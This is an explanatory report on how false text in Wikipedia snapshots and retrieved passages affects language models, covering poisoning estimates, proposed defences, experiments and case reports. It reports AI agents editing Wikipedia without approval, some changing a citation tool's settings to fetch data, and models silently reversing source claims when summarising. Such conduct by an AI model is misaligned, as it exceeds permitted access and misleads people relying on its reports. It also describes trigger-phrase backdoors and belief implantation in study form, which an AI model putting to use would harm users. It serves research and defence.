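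## Snapshot measurements: whether a short-lived false edit can be preserved

Any snapshot made while the false claim about John Seigenthaler was on Wikipedia would have included it. Editors remove most vandalism far sooner, but a snapshot can still preserve it. If someone replaces a correct date with a false one and the software copies the page before an editor reverts the change ten minutes later, the snapshot will keep the false date.

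This seldom happens by accident. With one snapshot a month, an edit made at a random moment has roughly this chance of getting into one:

chance ≈ time online / time between snapshots

An edit that lasts five minutes has about a 0.01% chance of being captured in a snapshot. The chance rises to 3% for an edit that lasts a day and 23% for one that lasts a week, and an edit that lasts a month or more is almost certain to be captured. The errors in snapshots are therefore mainly long-lived ones that patrollers miss. The odds change with data poisoning, which means deliberately placing false or harmful text in a model's training data.

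### How long reverted edits stay online

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how exposed Wikipedia's snapshots were to short-lived false edits. They collected every edit to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reverts by words that editors commonly use in their edit comments, and measured the time between each revert and the edit just before it.

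| Time since the edit | Share not yet reverted |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 35% |
| 1 hour | About 32% |
| 1 day | About 10% |

These are shares of the edits that somebody eventually reverted. Carlini and colleagues put the average time before an edit was reverted at 2.5 hours, which is probably too low. If 10% of the edits lasted at least 24 hours, they add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the 22% that lasted between an hour and a day add at least 0.2 more, for a total of at least 2.6 hours.

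Data from the French Wikipedia give a rough idea of how many such edits are online at once. *WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) traced the history of the encyclopedia's 2.75 million articles from August 2001 to April 2026. Editors had reverted 8.2 million revisions, or about 912 a day. If each stayed online for 2.5 hours, about 95 articles would contain one at any given moment, or one article in 29,000. If each stayed online for a full day, it would be about one in 3,000. Some of the reverted edits were good, and the count leaves out false edits that nobody has reverted.

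### The 6.5% estimate

Carlini and colleagues then combined the revert times with an estimate of when the software copied each article. They concluded that someone could have deliberately placed a false edit in the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles.

The 6.5% figure means that if someone had made one false edit to every article, about 65 in every 1,000 would have reached the snapshot before an editor reverted them. It doesn't mean that 6.5% of Wikipedia was false, or that one person could easily have made it so. Still, 6.5% is far more than the roughly 0.01% of training data that some earlier poisoning experiments had needed to corrupt.

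The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a text collection often used to train multilingual models. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were more exposed than the English one. Carlini and colleagues attribute the higher figures mainly to how the software copied smaller editions, so those figures aren't evidence of slower editors. The lowest figures are also doubtful, because the method gives very cautious estimates where people edit rarely. None of the researchers actively edited Wikipedia in any language, so they inferred each community's vocabulary for reverts from samples of comments.

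The differences between languages matter because developers have fewer alternatives to Wikipedia outside English. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Which way the estimate leans

The researchers did not edit Wikipedia because they thought planting false text there would be unethical. They inferred what would happen from other people's edits, and several of the researchers' choices affect the result.

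| Choice | Likely effect on the estimate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored rate limits and bans | Too high | Wikipedia would slow or block someone editing on this scale |
| Counted reverts of every kind | Probably too high | Disagreements over content can take longer to resolve than vandalism |
| Chose one setting with hindsight | Slightly too high | Nobody could have known the best value in advance |
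| Counted only edits that somebody reverted | Too low | False edits that nobody noticed are missing |
| Timed each revert from the edit just before it | Too low | The false edit may have been an earlier one |
| Made cautious assumptions about copying times | Too low | Some edits counted as failures would have been copied |
| Made no edits | Unknown | Editors might catch planted text faster or more slowly than the edits in the log |

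The choice to count every kind of revert is the hardest to assess. People often undo their own edits within minutes, and including these self-reverts would lower the estimate. In the Wikidata study by Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, self-reverts and edit wars made up more than half of the edits first labelled as reverted, so the effect could be large in either direction.

Rate limits and bans mainly hinder someone trying to change a large part of the encyclopedia. They do less to protect a single article, and one false drug dose can do more harm than many wrong dates. The 6.5% figure therefore probably overstates how much of Wikipedia one person could have corrupted, but it may understate the chance that a plausible falsehood in one neglected article would be preserved.

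The estimate describes what was feasible, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Carlini and colleagues "poison Wikipedia", but Carlini's team only downloaded and analysed Wikipedia's data.

Researchers should be able to look for evidence of real tampering in an old snapshot. They could match each article to its public edit history and count how many of the versions in the snapshot were reverted soon afterwards. Checking a sample of the reverted edits would give an estimate of how many were false. Carlini and colleagues did a similar check on two image collections and found no sign of tampering, but they didn't do one for Wikipedia.

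### How much one preserved edit matters

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train the original BERT, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection of training text. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. Using simulated comments, they estimate that false text posted in the comment sections of ordinary web pages could appear in about 0.13% of documents in a web crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Securing Wikipedia's snapshots would therefore remove only a small part of the risk for a developer who trains on the open web.

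The Signpost (2025) notes that developers get Wikipedia's text from the official dumps or, perhaps more often, from larger collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl also stores each page as it was when fetched, so a safer official snapshot wouldn't protect developers who got the articles from a crawl.

Anchoring makes a single snapshot much more important. KnowRL's checker looked up every claim in the English Wikipedia snapshot of November 1, 2023. A false sentence in that file could have decided the reward for a question, however small its share of the model's training text. The risk lasts as long as developers keep using the file. The KnowRL paper appeared in 2025, when newer snapshots were available that would have included more than a year of further corrections.

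### Two proposed defences

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in random order and spread the work over a longer period. A false edit would then have to stay online much longer to be sure of getting into the snapshot. If an edit lasts 2.5 hours and the software copies the article at a random time within 24 hours, the share of articles protected is:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The actual protection would probably be weaker, because the 2.5-hour average looks too low and 10% of reverted edits lasted more than a day. The calculation also depends on nobody restoring the false edit after an editor removes it.

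Their second proposal was to delay the snapshot and apply later corrections to it:

1. The software copies the article, including a false date that someone has just added.
2. Wikimedia holds the copy back for a set period, such as a day.
3. A trusted editor reverts the false date on the live page during that period.
4. The software makes the same correction in the copy, and Wikimedia releases it.

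The third step would count only changes by trusted editors, because otherwise someone could use the delay to remove true statements. Carlini and colleagues estimate that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so one-fifth as many would get through.

The delay is the better defence because it uses the editors' own corrections, but it works only if somebody notices the error in time. In the hoax study by Kumar and colleagues, half of the hoaxes that survived their first day lasted at least another month. A day's delay would not filter out those hoaxes, nor would it have filtered out the Châtellerault error, which lasted at least four years. The conference's reviewers also wanted more discussion of how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones, and of whether large-scale tampering would still be feasible with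 defences in place.

Developers of image collections have a simpler defence. Many collections are lists of web addresses, and the picture at an address can change after someone adds it to the list. After Carlini and colleagues alerted them, the maintainers of six collections in the study began publishing checksums that let users detect changed images. Checksums wouldn't solve Wikipedia's problem, because they would only confirm that a developer's copy matches the official snapshot, including any false edit in it.

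### How Wikimedia makes snapshots in 2026

Carlini and colleagues shared their findings and proposed defences with Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the vulnerability. Wikimedia has since changed how it produces snapshots, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision in January to publish a new set of export files and stop making mid-month snapshots. One user complained that the unannounced change had broken existing software, and staff agreed that they should have given notice.

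The new files come from an internal table that holds the current version of every page on every Wikimedia site. Staff update it daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, and automated checks monitor data quality. In another Phabricator task, staff discuss service targets such as completeness (whether revisions are missing) and freshness (how quickly changes reach the table). A snapshot could meet both targets and still contain vandalism, and delaying it to give editors time to make corrections would make it less fresh.

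None of these records mentions random ordering or a delay for reverts, and Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikimedia adopted either, though it could have done so without announcing it. The 6.5% estimate is for the old process as it worked in 2022, so the new files would need their own measurement.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the older XML files as deprecated and directs people to the new exports. But in the January discussion, a staff member said there was no plan to stop producing one of the older files, which contains articles, templates and media descriptions without their full history. A developer who wants only the current text of articles may well still choose that file.

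Monthly snapshots provide fewer chances for a short-lived edit to be copied, but each snapshot remains the newest for longer. A developer who downloads every new snapshot could have to wait a month for a correction that might previously have come in about two weeks.

### What paid feeds change

Wikimedia Enterprise's customers can get corrections much sooner. According to its *Snapshot API*, snapshots are free once a month, and paying customers can have them weekly or daily. The company also says that its paid stream of live changes includes edits the community later hides or fixes, so a customer will almost certainly receive both a false edit that lasts five minutes and its correction. A chatbot that retrieves articles can then use the corrected text, but a company that trains a model still uses a copy from one moment, and any false edit in that copy stays in the training data.

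The files also include information that can help a customer decide whether to accept an edit. Since May 2024, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*, this has included a score from a revert-risk model. In one example from the documentation, the model estimates a 39% chance that an edit to the article on squirrels will be reverted. The record shows that 382 editors watch the page and that only established accounts can edit it. A customer who rejected edits scoring above 30% would wait for the next version, but one with an 85% limit would accept this one.

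Wikimedia leaves that choice to the customer. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes this information as context, not a filter or a judgement about whether an edit is good. The score is useful against obvious vandalism but much less so against a plausible change of date. It also covers only the latest edit, which makes it a poor guide to older errors in the article. According to the documentation, snapshots may also contain a small number of deleted articles, which disappear from later snapshots. A hoax could therefore remain available briefly after its deletion.

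### Cleaning a snapshot after downloading it

Developers can add a defence themselves without waiting for Wikimedia. Joubert built the French dataset from a download that contains every past version of each article. The software detected exact reverts and excluded both the reverted edits and the reverts themselves from its record of how the text changed. This removed 13.8 million revisions, or 9% of the total, so most brief vandalism does not appear in that record.

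This method can't remove a false edit that editors reverted only after the software copied the page, because the revert isn't in the file. A developer could solve this by taking the article text from March and using the history published in April to find edits in that text that editors had since reverted. That would give editors about a month to make corrections, much longer than the day that Carlini and colleagues considered, and Wikimedia wouldn't have to change anything. The text would be a month older, and the developer would lose some good edits that editors had reverted by mistake.

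## Controlled experiments: what false source text does to a model

A false date in a snapshot does harm only if it changes what a model says. Researchers have tested for this effect by deliberately putting false text in a model's training data or in the prompt with a question. False training text changes the model itself and can affect any later answer, while a false passage in the prompt, such as one that search software retrieves, affects only that conversation.

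To tell whether false source text caused a model's wrong answer, researchers need to compare the model with one that never saw that text. This is because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves, the usual training objective leads to errors even when the training text contains none.

### Planting a behaviour

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet they worked about equally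 well on both.

This weakens the common reassurance that a little bad text has little effect in a large corpus. But writing gibberish after a trigger phrase is very different from believing that a dukedom began in 1492. Nothing else in the training text shows what should follow the trigger phrase, so no other document contradicts the planted ones. Every document that gives the right date for the dukedom contradicts the false one. The false date also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, however users word them.

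Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and did not check whether the gibberish would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, they planted a behaviour in a 6.9-billion-parameter model that made it switch from English to German. The effect slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

### Planting a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant false beliefs directly. In their main experiments, they further trained a finished 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents that all treated one false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. That is 160 times the 250 documents that produced gibberish, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because 40,000 was the number the researchers chose, not the smallest that would work, and their model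 had already finished its training.

Models usually adopted plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested this belief with indirect tasks such as writing software for a smart oven. Models mostly kept their implanted beliefs when told that their training had included something false, and when a second model argued against those beliefs for four turns. Blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up less well. In a smaller model, the researchers could identify most of the implanted claims as false from the model's internal activity, but not the most plausible ones.

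A wrong date for a minor French duchy is a plausible falsehood. A model that had absorbed it this deeply would repeat it honestly, so a test for lying such as MASK would not flag it.

### When the training text disagrees with itself

Training text often contains both the true and the false version of a fact. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this with small models and mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one from an error generator. Krestnikov compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the incorrect solutions the generator could produce. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

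When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, this fell to 48.8%, showing no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference in either case. A consistent false rule may be as easy to learn as a true one, but two experiments designed to confirm a similar idea failed to do so. One false rule that was built differently also did slightly worse than the truth, so consistency alone doesn't explain the results.

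If facts in an encyclopedia behave like these problems, an isolated typing error should do less damage than a misconception that many articles repeat. But these were very small models solving artificial problems, so the result only suggests what might happen when a large model learns history.

### A planted preference fades

Graf and colleagues tracked the effect of planted text through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and instruction tuning, in which it learns from example conversations. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of material favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring that rival than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

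The table shows the shift, in percentage points, from a model of the same size trained without the planted text. Here the planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the words and pieces of words the model was trained on.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
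| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining shifted all the models by a similar amount, but the larger ones kept much less of the shift after instruction tuning, which contained no planted text. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers tested each pair of rivals with only 20 held-out examples, so a shift of two or three points could be noise. With a hundredth as much planted text, the largest model kept 2.3 points of an 11.2-point shift, or about 21%. The results also concern preferences between companies, which are matters of opinion, and a model might retain a factual error such as a false date more or less firmly.

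The smallest amount of planted text was much larger than one mistake in one article. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% of the training text is about 520,000 tokens, while the wrong date in the Châtellerault table takes up only a few. These experiments give no evidence that a single faulty entry would noticeably change what a model learns in pretraining.

### How anchoring gives one error more weight

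Wikipedia also makes up only a small share of ordinary pretraining text, at 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 collection that Graf and colleagues used. A small share is not enough protection by itself, since 250 documents affected the model in the gibberish experiment even though they were a far smaller share. Other text that states a fact correctly protects it, and there is plenty of such text for a well-known date, but there may be very little for a date in the history of a minor duchy.

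Anchoring removes much of this protection. Suppose 30 documents in the pretraining text mention when the dukedom of Châtellerault began, and 29 give the correct year, 1515, while Wikipedia's table gives 1492. If the developer then adds a factuality reward that searches only Wikipedia and finds the table, the score depends on the table's false date, and the other 29 documents have no effect on it.

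The planted preference faded during instruction tuning, when the models trained on text that didn't repeat it. Developers usually apply a factuality reward after pretraining too. If its reference text repeats an error the model learned in pretraining, the reward can strengthen that error when training on clean text might have weakened it.

### A false passage in the prompt

Retrieval puts text from the corpus directly into the model's prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 short factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each model answered first without help, then again with a false sentence placed before the question. In another version, the conversation included the model's first answer, followed by a message that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, a further version included an instruction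 to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence before the question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
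| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The last column leaves out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the model's own answer. Across all 100 questions, the three commercial models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) followed the false sentence only 5% or 6% of the time.

By default, the commercial models were the most likely to accept a false sentence, but they were also much better at rejecting it when told to. In a version that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it still switched to the answer in the false sentence on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, the same rate as for those it had answered wrongly.

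Models kept their own answers more often on well-known subjects. Claude switched from its own answer on 95% of the questions about the least-known subjects and 72% of those about the best-known. The dukes of Châtellerault would presumably be among the least known.

Jeripity Venkata also tried the opposite instruction, to answer only from the document, and all five models followed it almost every time. A developer would anchor a model with a similar prompt, so the anchored model would probably repeat most of the errors in the passages it retrieved. The experiment was artificial in that the false sentence came without a source, and a model could reasonably take it as something the user wanted it to assume. Each prompt also contained only one claim, whereas a search of Wikipedia might return a second passage with the correct date.

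### Plausible passages and supporting evidence

A passage can sway a model that has been told to ignore it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first identified which answers a model consistently favoured, then showed it a passage and told it to rely on its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

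The plausible passages came from existing collections in which more than one answer has support, including the one Hou and colleagues built from contradictions in Wikipedia. So when GPT-5.2 changed its answer, it failed to follow the instruction, but it didn't always replace a true answer with a false one. The result still suggests that telling a model to trust its own knowledge gives weak protection against the errors a good encyclopedia is likely to contain, since most of them look plausible.

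A false passage can also lead a model to wrong answers that the passage doesn't contain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. The models repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of cases, gave a different wrong answer in 36.2%, and gave the correct answer in only 4.3%. These figures exclude questions the models declined to answer.

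Models are more likely to believe false claims that come with fabricated evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5, with and without such evidence. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91. The much smaller Llama3-8B went from 2.00 to 3.39, so greater ability did not protect GPT-5. Some of this credulity is reasonable, because experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and a careful human reader with no other sources might have believed it too. The result matters for Wikipedia because its false statements often appear alongside true ones and carry citations, and a model that sees only the retrieved text can't check whether a citation supports the claim.

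A more capable model resisted false text better when it was asked to act. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments and schedules, then asked them to act on each one using simulated tools. Gemini-3.6-Flash took the harmful action 48% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% for four smaller open models. When the researchers first asked each model how credible the notice was, Gemini's rate fell to 29%. But every model still acted on some notices it had just rated untrustworthy, from 27% of them for Gemini to 99% for Qwen3-14B. A simple warning cut Gemini's rate of harmful actions to 7%, but Gemini then carried out only 48% of genuine requests, down from 89%.

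### Following a passage without believing it

A model that repeats a false passage may still hold evidence that the passage is false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* When the model agreed with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. When the researchers translated its internal activity into words, those words also included "false" and "incorrect." Slocum and colleagues had similarly found that models often dropped beliefs supplied only in a prompt when someone challenged those beliefs.

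Retrieval has an advantage over training when the model names its source. If a model answers that the dukedom began in 1492 "according to the passage", the reader knows where to look for the mistake.

Training can remove this advantage. Sutradhar and Roger trained the same model on generated documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. On facts it hadn't trained on, the share of answers that used the false fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%, and the model's internal activity no longer marked the false facts as false. Further training to stop the model from mentioning the prompt raised the share further, but the researchers warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy.

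The researchers wanted this result because they were trying to make models believe false facts during safety tests. It also points to a risk for developers who train models to use retrieved passages, since a model can learn to present a source's claims as its own knowledge.

### Silent departures from a source

Models sometimes depart from a source without telling the reader. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim. In each pair, one document made a claim that models generally agree with, and the other made a conflicting claim. They asked 22 models and training versions of models to summarise each document, and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

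Every model tested was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and tended to be wider in larger models. It was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap and reported only 66.7% of the conflicting claims faithfully.

Those numbers combine different failures. On documents about safety and social topics, Claude refused in 46.6% of cases, which a reader can see, and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of cases before preference training and 46.9% after it. Preference training teaches a model to give the kinds of answers that human or AI judges prefer.

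When a model silently corrects an error in a source, its answer can be more accurate about the world while misreporting the source. If a user asks what date the Châtellerault table gives and the model replies 1515, it has misreported the table, and nobody is prompted to correct the table's error.

This problem is probably less common with dates than with health or prejudice. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the average gap among open models was 30.6 points on safety topics but 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and it almost disappeared on subjective questions, where the models had no strong default answer. A model with little information about Châtellerault would probably copy the table. The form of the document matters too. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time when asked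 directly, but they mostly softened the claims and almost never reversed them.

Attempted fixes helped only in part. Instructing models to be faithful improved most of the 15 tested but made five worse. The instruction told models not to add any opinion or judgement, which also ruled out honest disclaimers. One Gemma model's faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points, largely because before the instruction it had been reporting claims accurately and adding its disagreement separately. Retraining a model to prefer faithful summaries roughly halved its gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

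These departures are compatible with the near-total obedience that Jeripity Venkata found. Models readily accept a false answer to a trivia question, but they are more likely to alter a source that contradicts a firm belief or their safety training. A developer therefore can't assume that an anchored model will pass on the corpus's errors unchanged, or that it will filter them out.

### The experiment that is missing

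No published experiment appears to have rewarded a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for agreeing with a corpus with known errors. The tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude changed only the prompt, and the training experiments used smaller models.

A direct test could start with contradictions like those Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia, after people had established which side of each was true. Researchers would train one copy of a model with a factuality reward based on the uncorrected snapshot and another with a reward based on a corrected version. They would then ask both copies about the disputed facts without supplying any passage. The first copy might repeat the error, keep the right answer, decline to answer or mention both claims. If it repeated the error, its internal activity might show whether it still represented that claim as false.

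Such a test should include errors that the training questions did not cover. In the experiment by Sutradhar and Roger, training on just 100 facts raised the model's acceptance of unfamiliar ones from 9% to 65%. They designed the training to have this effect, and a factuality reward might not have it. If it did, training on thousands of questions that Wikipedia answers correctly could teach a model to defer to Wikipedia even where it is wrong. Researchers would also need to measure how much retraining it takes to remove an error after an editor has corrected the page.

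## Case reports: when editorial control fails

A false edit stays in an article until someone who can revert it notices it and wants it gone. For about nine years, the people with the most power over Croatian Wikipedia preferred the false versions of articles. On Chinese Wikipedia, editors failed to notice for a decade that one writer was making things up.

Cases like these show that editorial control can fail and how it happened, but not how often, because we know only about the failures that somebody discovered and reported. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, so each documented takeover of one raises the minimum share affected by about 0.3 percentage points but sets no upper limit on that share.

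### A captured edition

Croatian Wikipedia has about 220,000 articles. At one count, it had 490 users active in the previous month and 13 administrators, so a few determined people could dominate it. In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of disinformation on the site. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the Foundation found that a group of administrators had de facto control from 2011 to 2020. They seem to have been friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies. They systematically wrote and edited articles that revised history, often in line with the views of the Croatian far right. The assessment's term for this was "project capture".

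Croatian newspapers reported the takeover in 2013, and the education minister advised pupils not to rely on the site, but the group kept control for seven more years. An editor whose accurate correction is removed can normally appeal to an administrator, but here the administrators belonged to the group. The usual defences would have helped the group. For example, a scoring model trained on the site's reverts would have learned to flag the edits that the group disliked.

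Critics also took the dispute to Wikimedia's central discussion site, which is open to volunteers from all the projects. The Signpost quotes the assessment's author on the "evident failure" of that process and the lack of any adequate alternative. The author considered this a significant weakness in Wikimedia's governance that affected more than the Croatian Wikipedia. The author also blamed an unusual local situation, in which speakers of closely related languages have separate Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions. Editors who lost an argument on one edition could move to another, which presumably left the group with fewer opponents.

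Wikimedia eventually banned one of the administrators. A ban prevents further damage, but other editors still have to review nine years of articles.

Developers who used the site during those years have copies of what the group wrote. The multilingual version of BERT, released in 2018, was trained entirely on Wikipedia, so its Croatian text came from an edition under the group's control. The harm was probably small, since BERT was not designed to answer questions by itself. A factuality reward based on the same text would be more dangerous, because it would penalise a model for contradicting the group.

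### The dispute over Holocaust history in Poland

A small group of editors may dominate one subject on the English Wikipedia, even though the whole site is far too large for a dozen people to run. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a group of committed editors of doing this for the previous decade. The two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion, noticeboard and arbitration pages, and interviewed editors. They concluded that the articles minimised Polish antisemitism, exaggerated the role of Poles in saving Jews, and insinuated that most Jews supported Communism. In their view, this matched the version of history that right-wing Polish nationalists promote.

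Nathan TeBlunthuis, who reviewed the essay for The Signpost, accepted its main finding and called it an important contribution. The accused editors rejected the accusation and argued that the historians had misrepresented their edits. prchiz.pl's *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) links to replies by Piotr Konieczny, in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza, and by an editor known as Volunteer Marek, on Substack. Konieczny is also one of three authors credited on the issue of the research newsletter that carried TeBlunthuis's review.

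In May 2023, the English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that handles the most serious disputes, banned three editors from the subject. One of the three had opposed the editors whom the historians Grabowski and Klein accused. The committee also required editors to reach agreement before restoring a disputed non-academic source in this area. It rules on how editors behave, not on what articles should say, so its decision didn't correct any of the 25 articles or establish whether the historians were right about them.

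This kind of distortion is hard to detect by checking facts one at a time. Suppose a district's records describe ten people who sheltered Jews and ten who betrayed them, and an article covers all ten rescuers but only one betrayer. Every sentence is true, so a checker that splits the article into atomic facts would give it a perfect score. But a reader, or a model trained on the article, would conclude that rescue was ten times as common as betrayal.

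### Ten years of invented Russian history

While looking for ideas on Chinese Wikipedia, a fantasy novelist called Yifan found an article about the great silver mine of Kashin, a real Russian town that never had such a mine. According to the article, 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had worked there, and the princes of Tver and the dukes of Moscow had fought over it between 1305 and 1485. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how Yifan worked out that the mine was made up. The Russian articles on the period were shorter than the Chinese ones or did not exist, and a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

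The author, whose username was Zhemao, began in 2010 with false stories about a Qing dynasty official and turned to stories about Russia in 2012. She created 206 articles, contributed to hundreds more and wrote several million words, using at least four accounts that supported one another. On her profile, she claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history. In her apology, she said she was a housewife with a high-school education and had invented most of the entries to fill gaps left by the first few.

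This explains why the hoax lasted much longer than most, which patrollers catch within an hour. A lone false article may conflict with the articles around it, but Zhemao had written many of those too. A tool that searches Wikipedia for contradictions, like the one built by Semnani and colleagues, could have found the mine well supported by the articles on the war. Yifan succeeded because he looked outside the Chinese edition and read a source cited in a footnote.

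Chinese Wikipedia's editors banned the accounts and had deleted most of the invented articles by mid-June 2022. They kept a few that other contributors had improved, and reverted Zhemao's changes to existing articles. Their notice warned that some affected entries might remain and that the false history might have spread to other sites. Snapshots of the site from the previous decade still contain the false history.

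Chinese Wikipedia now has 1.4 million articles, about 6,900 for each of these 206, so the 206 would hardly change an estimate of its overall accuracy. But a model anchored to it could have been wrong about much of medieval Tver. Sixth Tone also made a new mistake while correcting the record. Its article at first treated the town of Kashin as fictional, and its editors learned from a Russian news site that the town is real.

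### A paid operation

Unlike Zhemao, who apparently wrote for pleasure, some people edit for money, and Wikimedia's terms of use require them to disclose who is paying. In August 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that editors of the English Wikipedia had blocked 381 accounts belonging to an undisclosed paid operation, which they named Orangemoody after the first account they identified. The editors also deleted 210 articles, most of which promoted businesses or artists. The operation had demanded money from some of the people it wrote about, including people whose own draft articles Wikipedia had rejected.

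Volunteers uncovered this operation themselves. Their investigation covered edits from late April to early August 2015, although the nature of the edits suggested that the operation had begun earlier. Once the volunteers had connected the accounts, they could remove the articles together, which was easier than deciding how to handle nine years of edits on Croatian history.

Blocking the accounts that write flattering articles doesn't remove the demand for them. A promotional page may also contain few false statements and still mislead by leaving out lawsuits or bad reviews. A factuality reward could then penalise a model for mentioning what the page left out, as it could with the safety warnings missing from Wikipedia's drug pages.

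### Automated editors

The English Wikipedia allows people to run editing bots if they disclose the bots and get approval first. In early March 2026, editors found that an account called TomWikiAssist was run by an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision. They blocked the account indefinitely for running unapproved scripts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial AI company.

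Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked important material and set the agent to add it. The agent chose the articles and made its changes without human approval. According to a post on the agent's blog, this went on for weeks before the block, and the edits were accurate and properly cited. The post is weak evidence of accuracy because the same software wrote the post and the edits. Jacobs acknowledged that he might have suggested that the agent write about the experience. He called the block an overreaction. Later in March, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for suggesting copyedits and helping with translation.

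The Wikimedia Foundation had more trouble tracing a larger group of agents, which it believes OpenAI operated. It started looking only after reports that OpenAI's agents had misused other websites, and announced its findings on October 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that the agents had made edits without seeking approval, though not on pages that general readers see. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", where people practise editing. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites.

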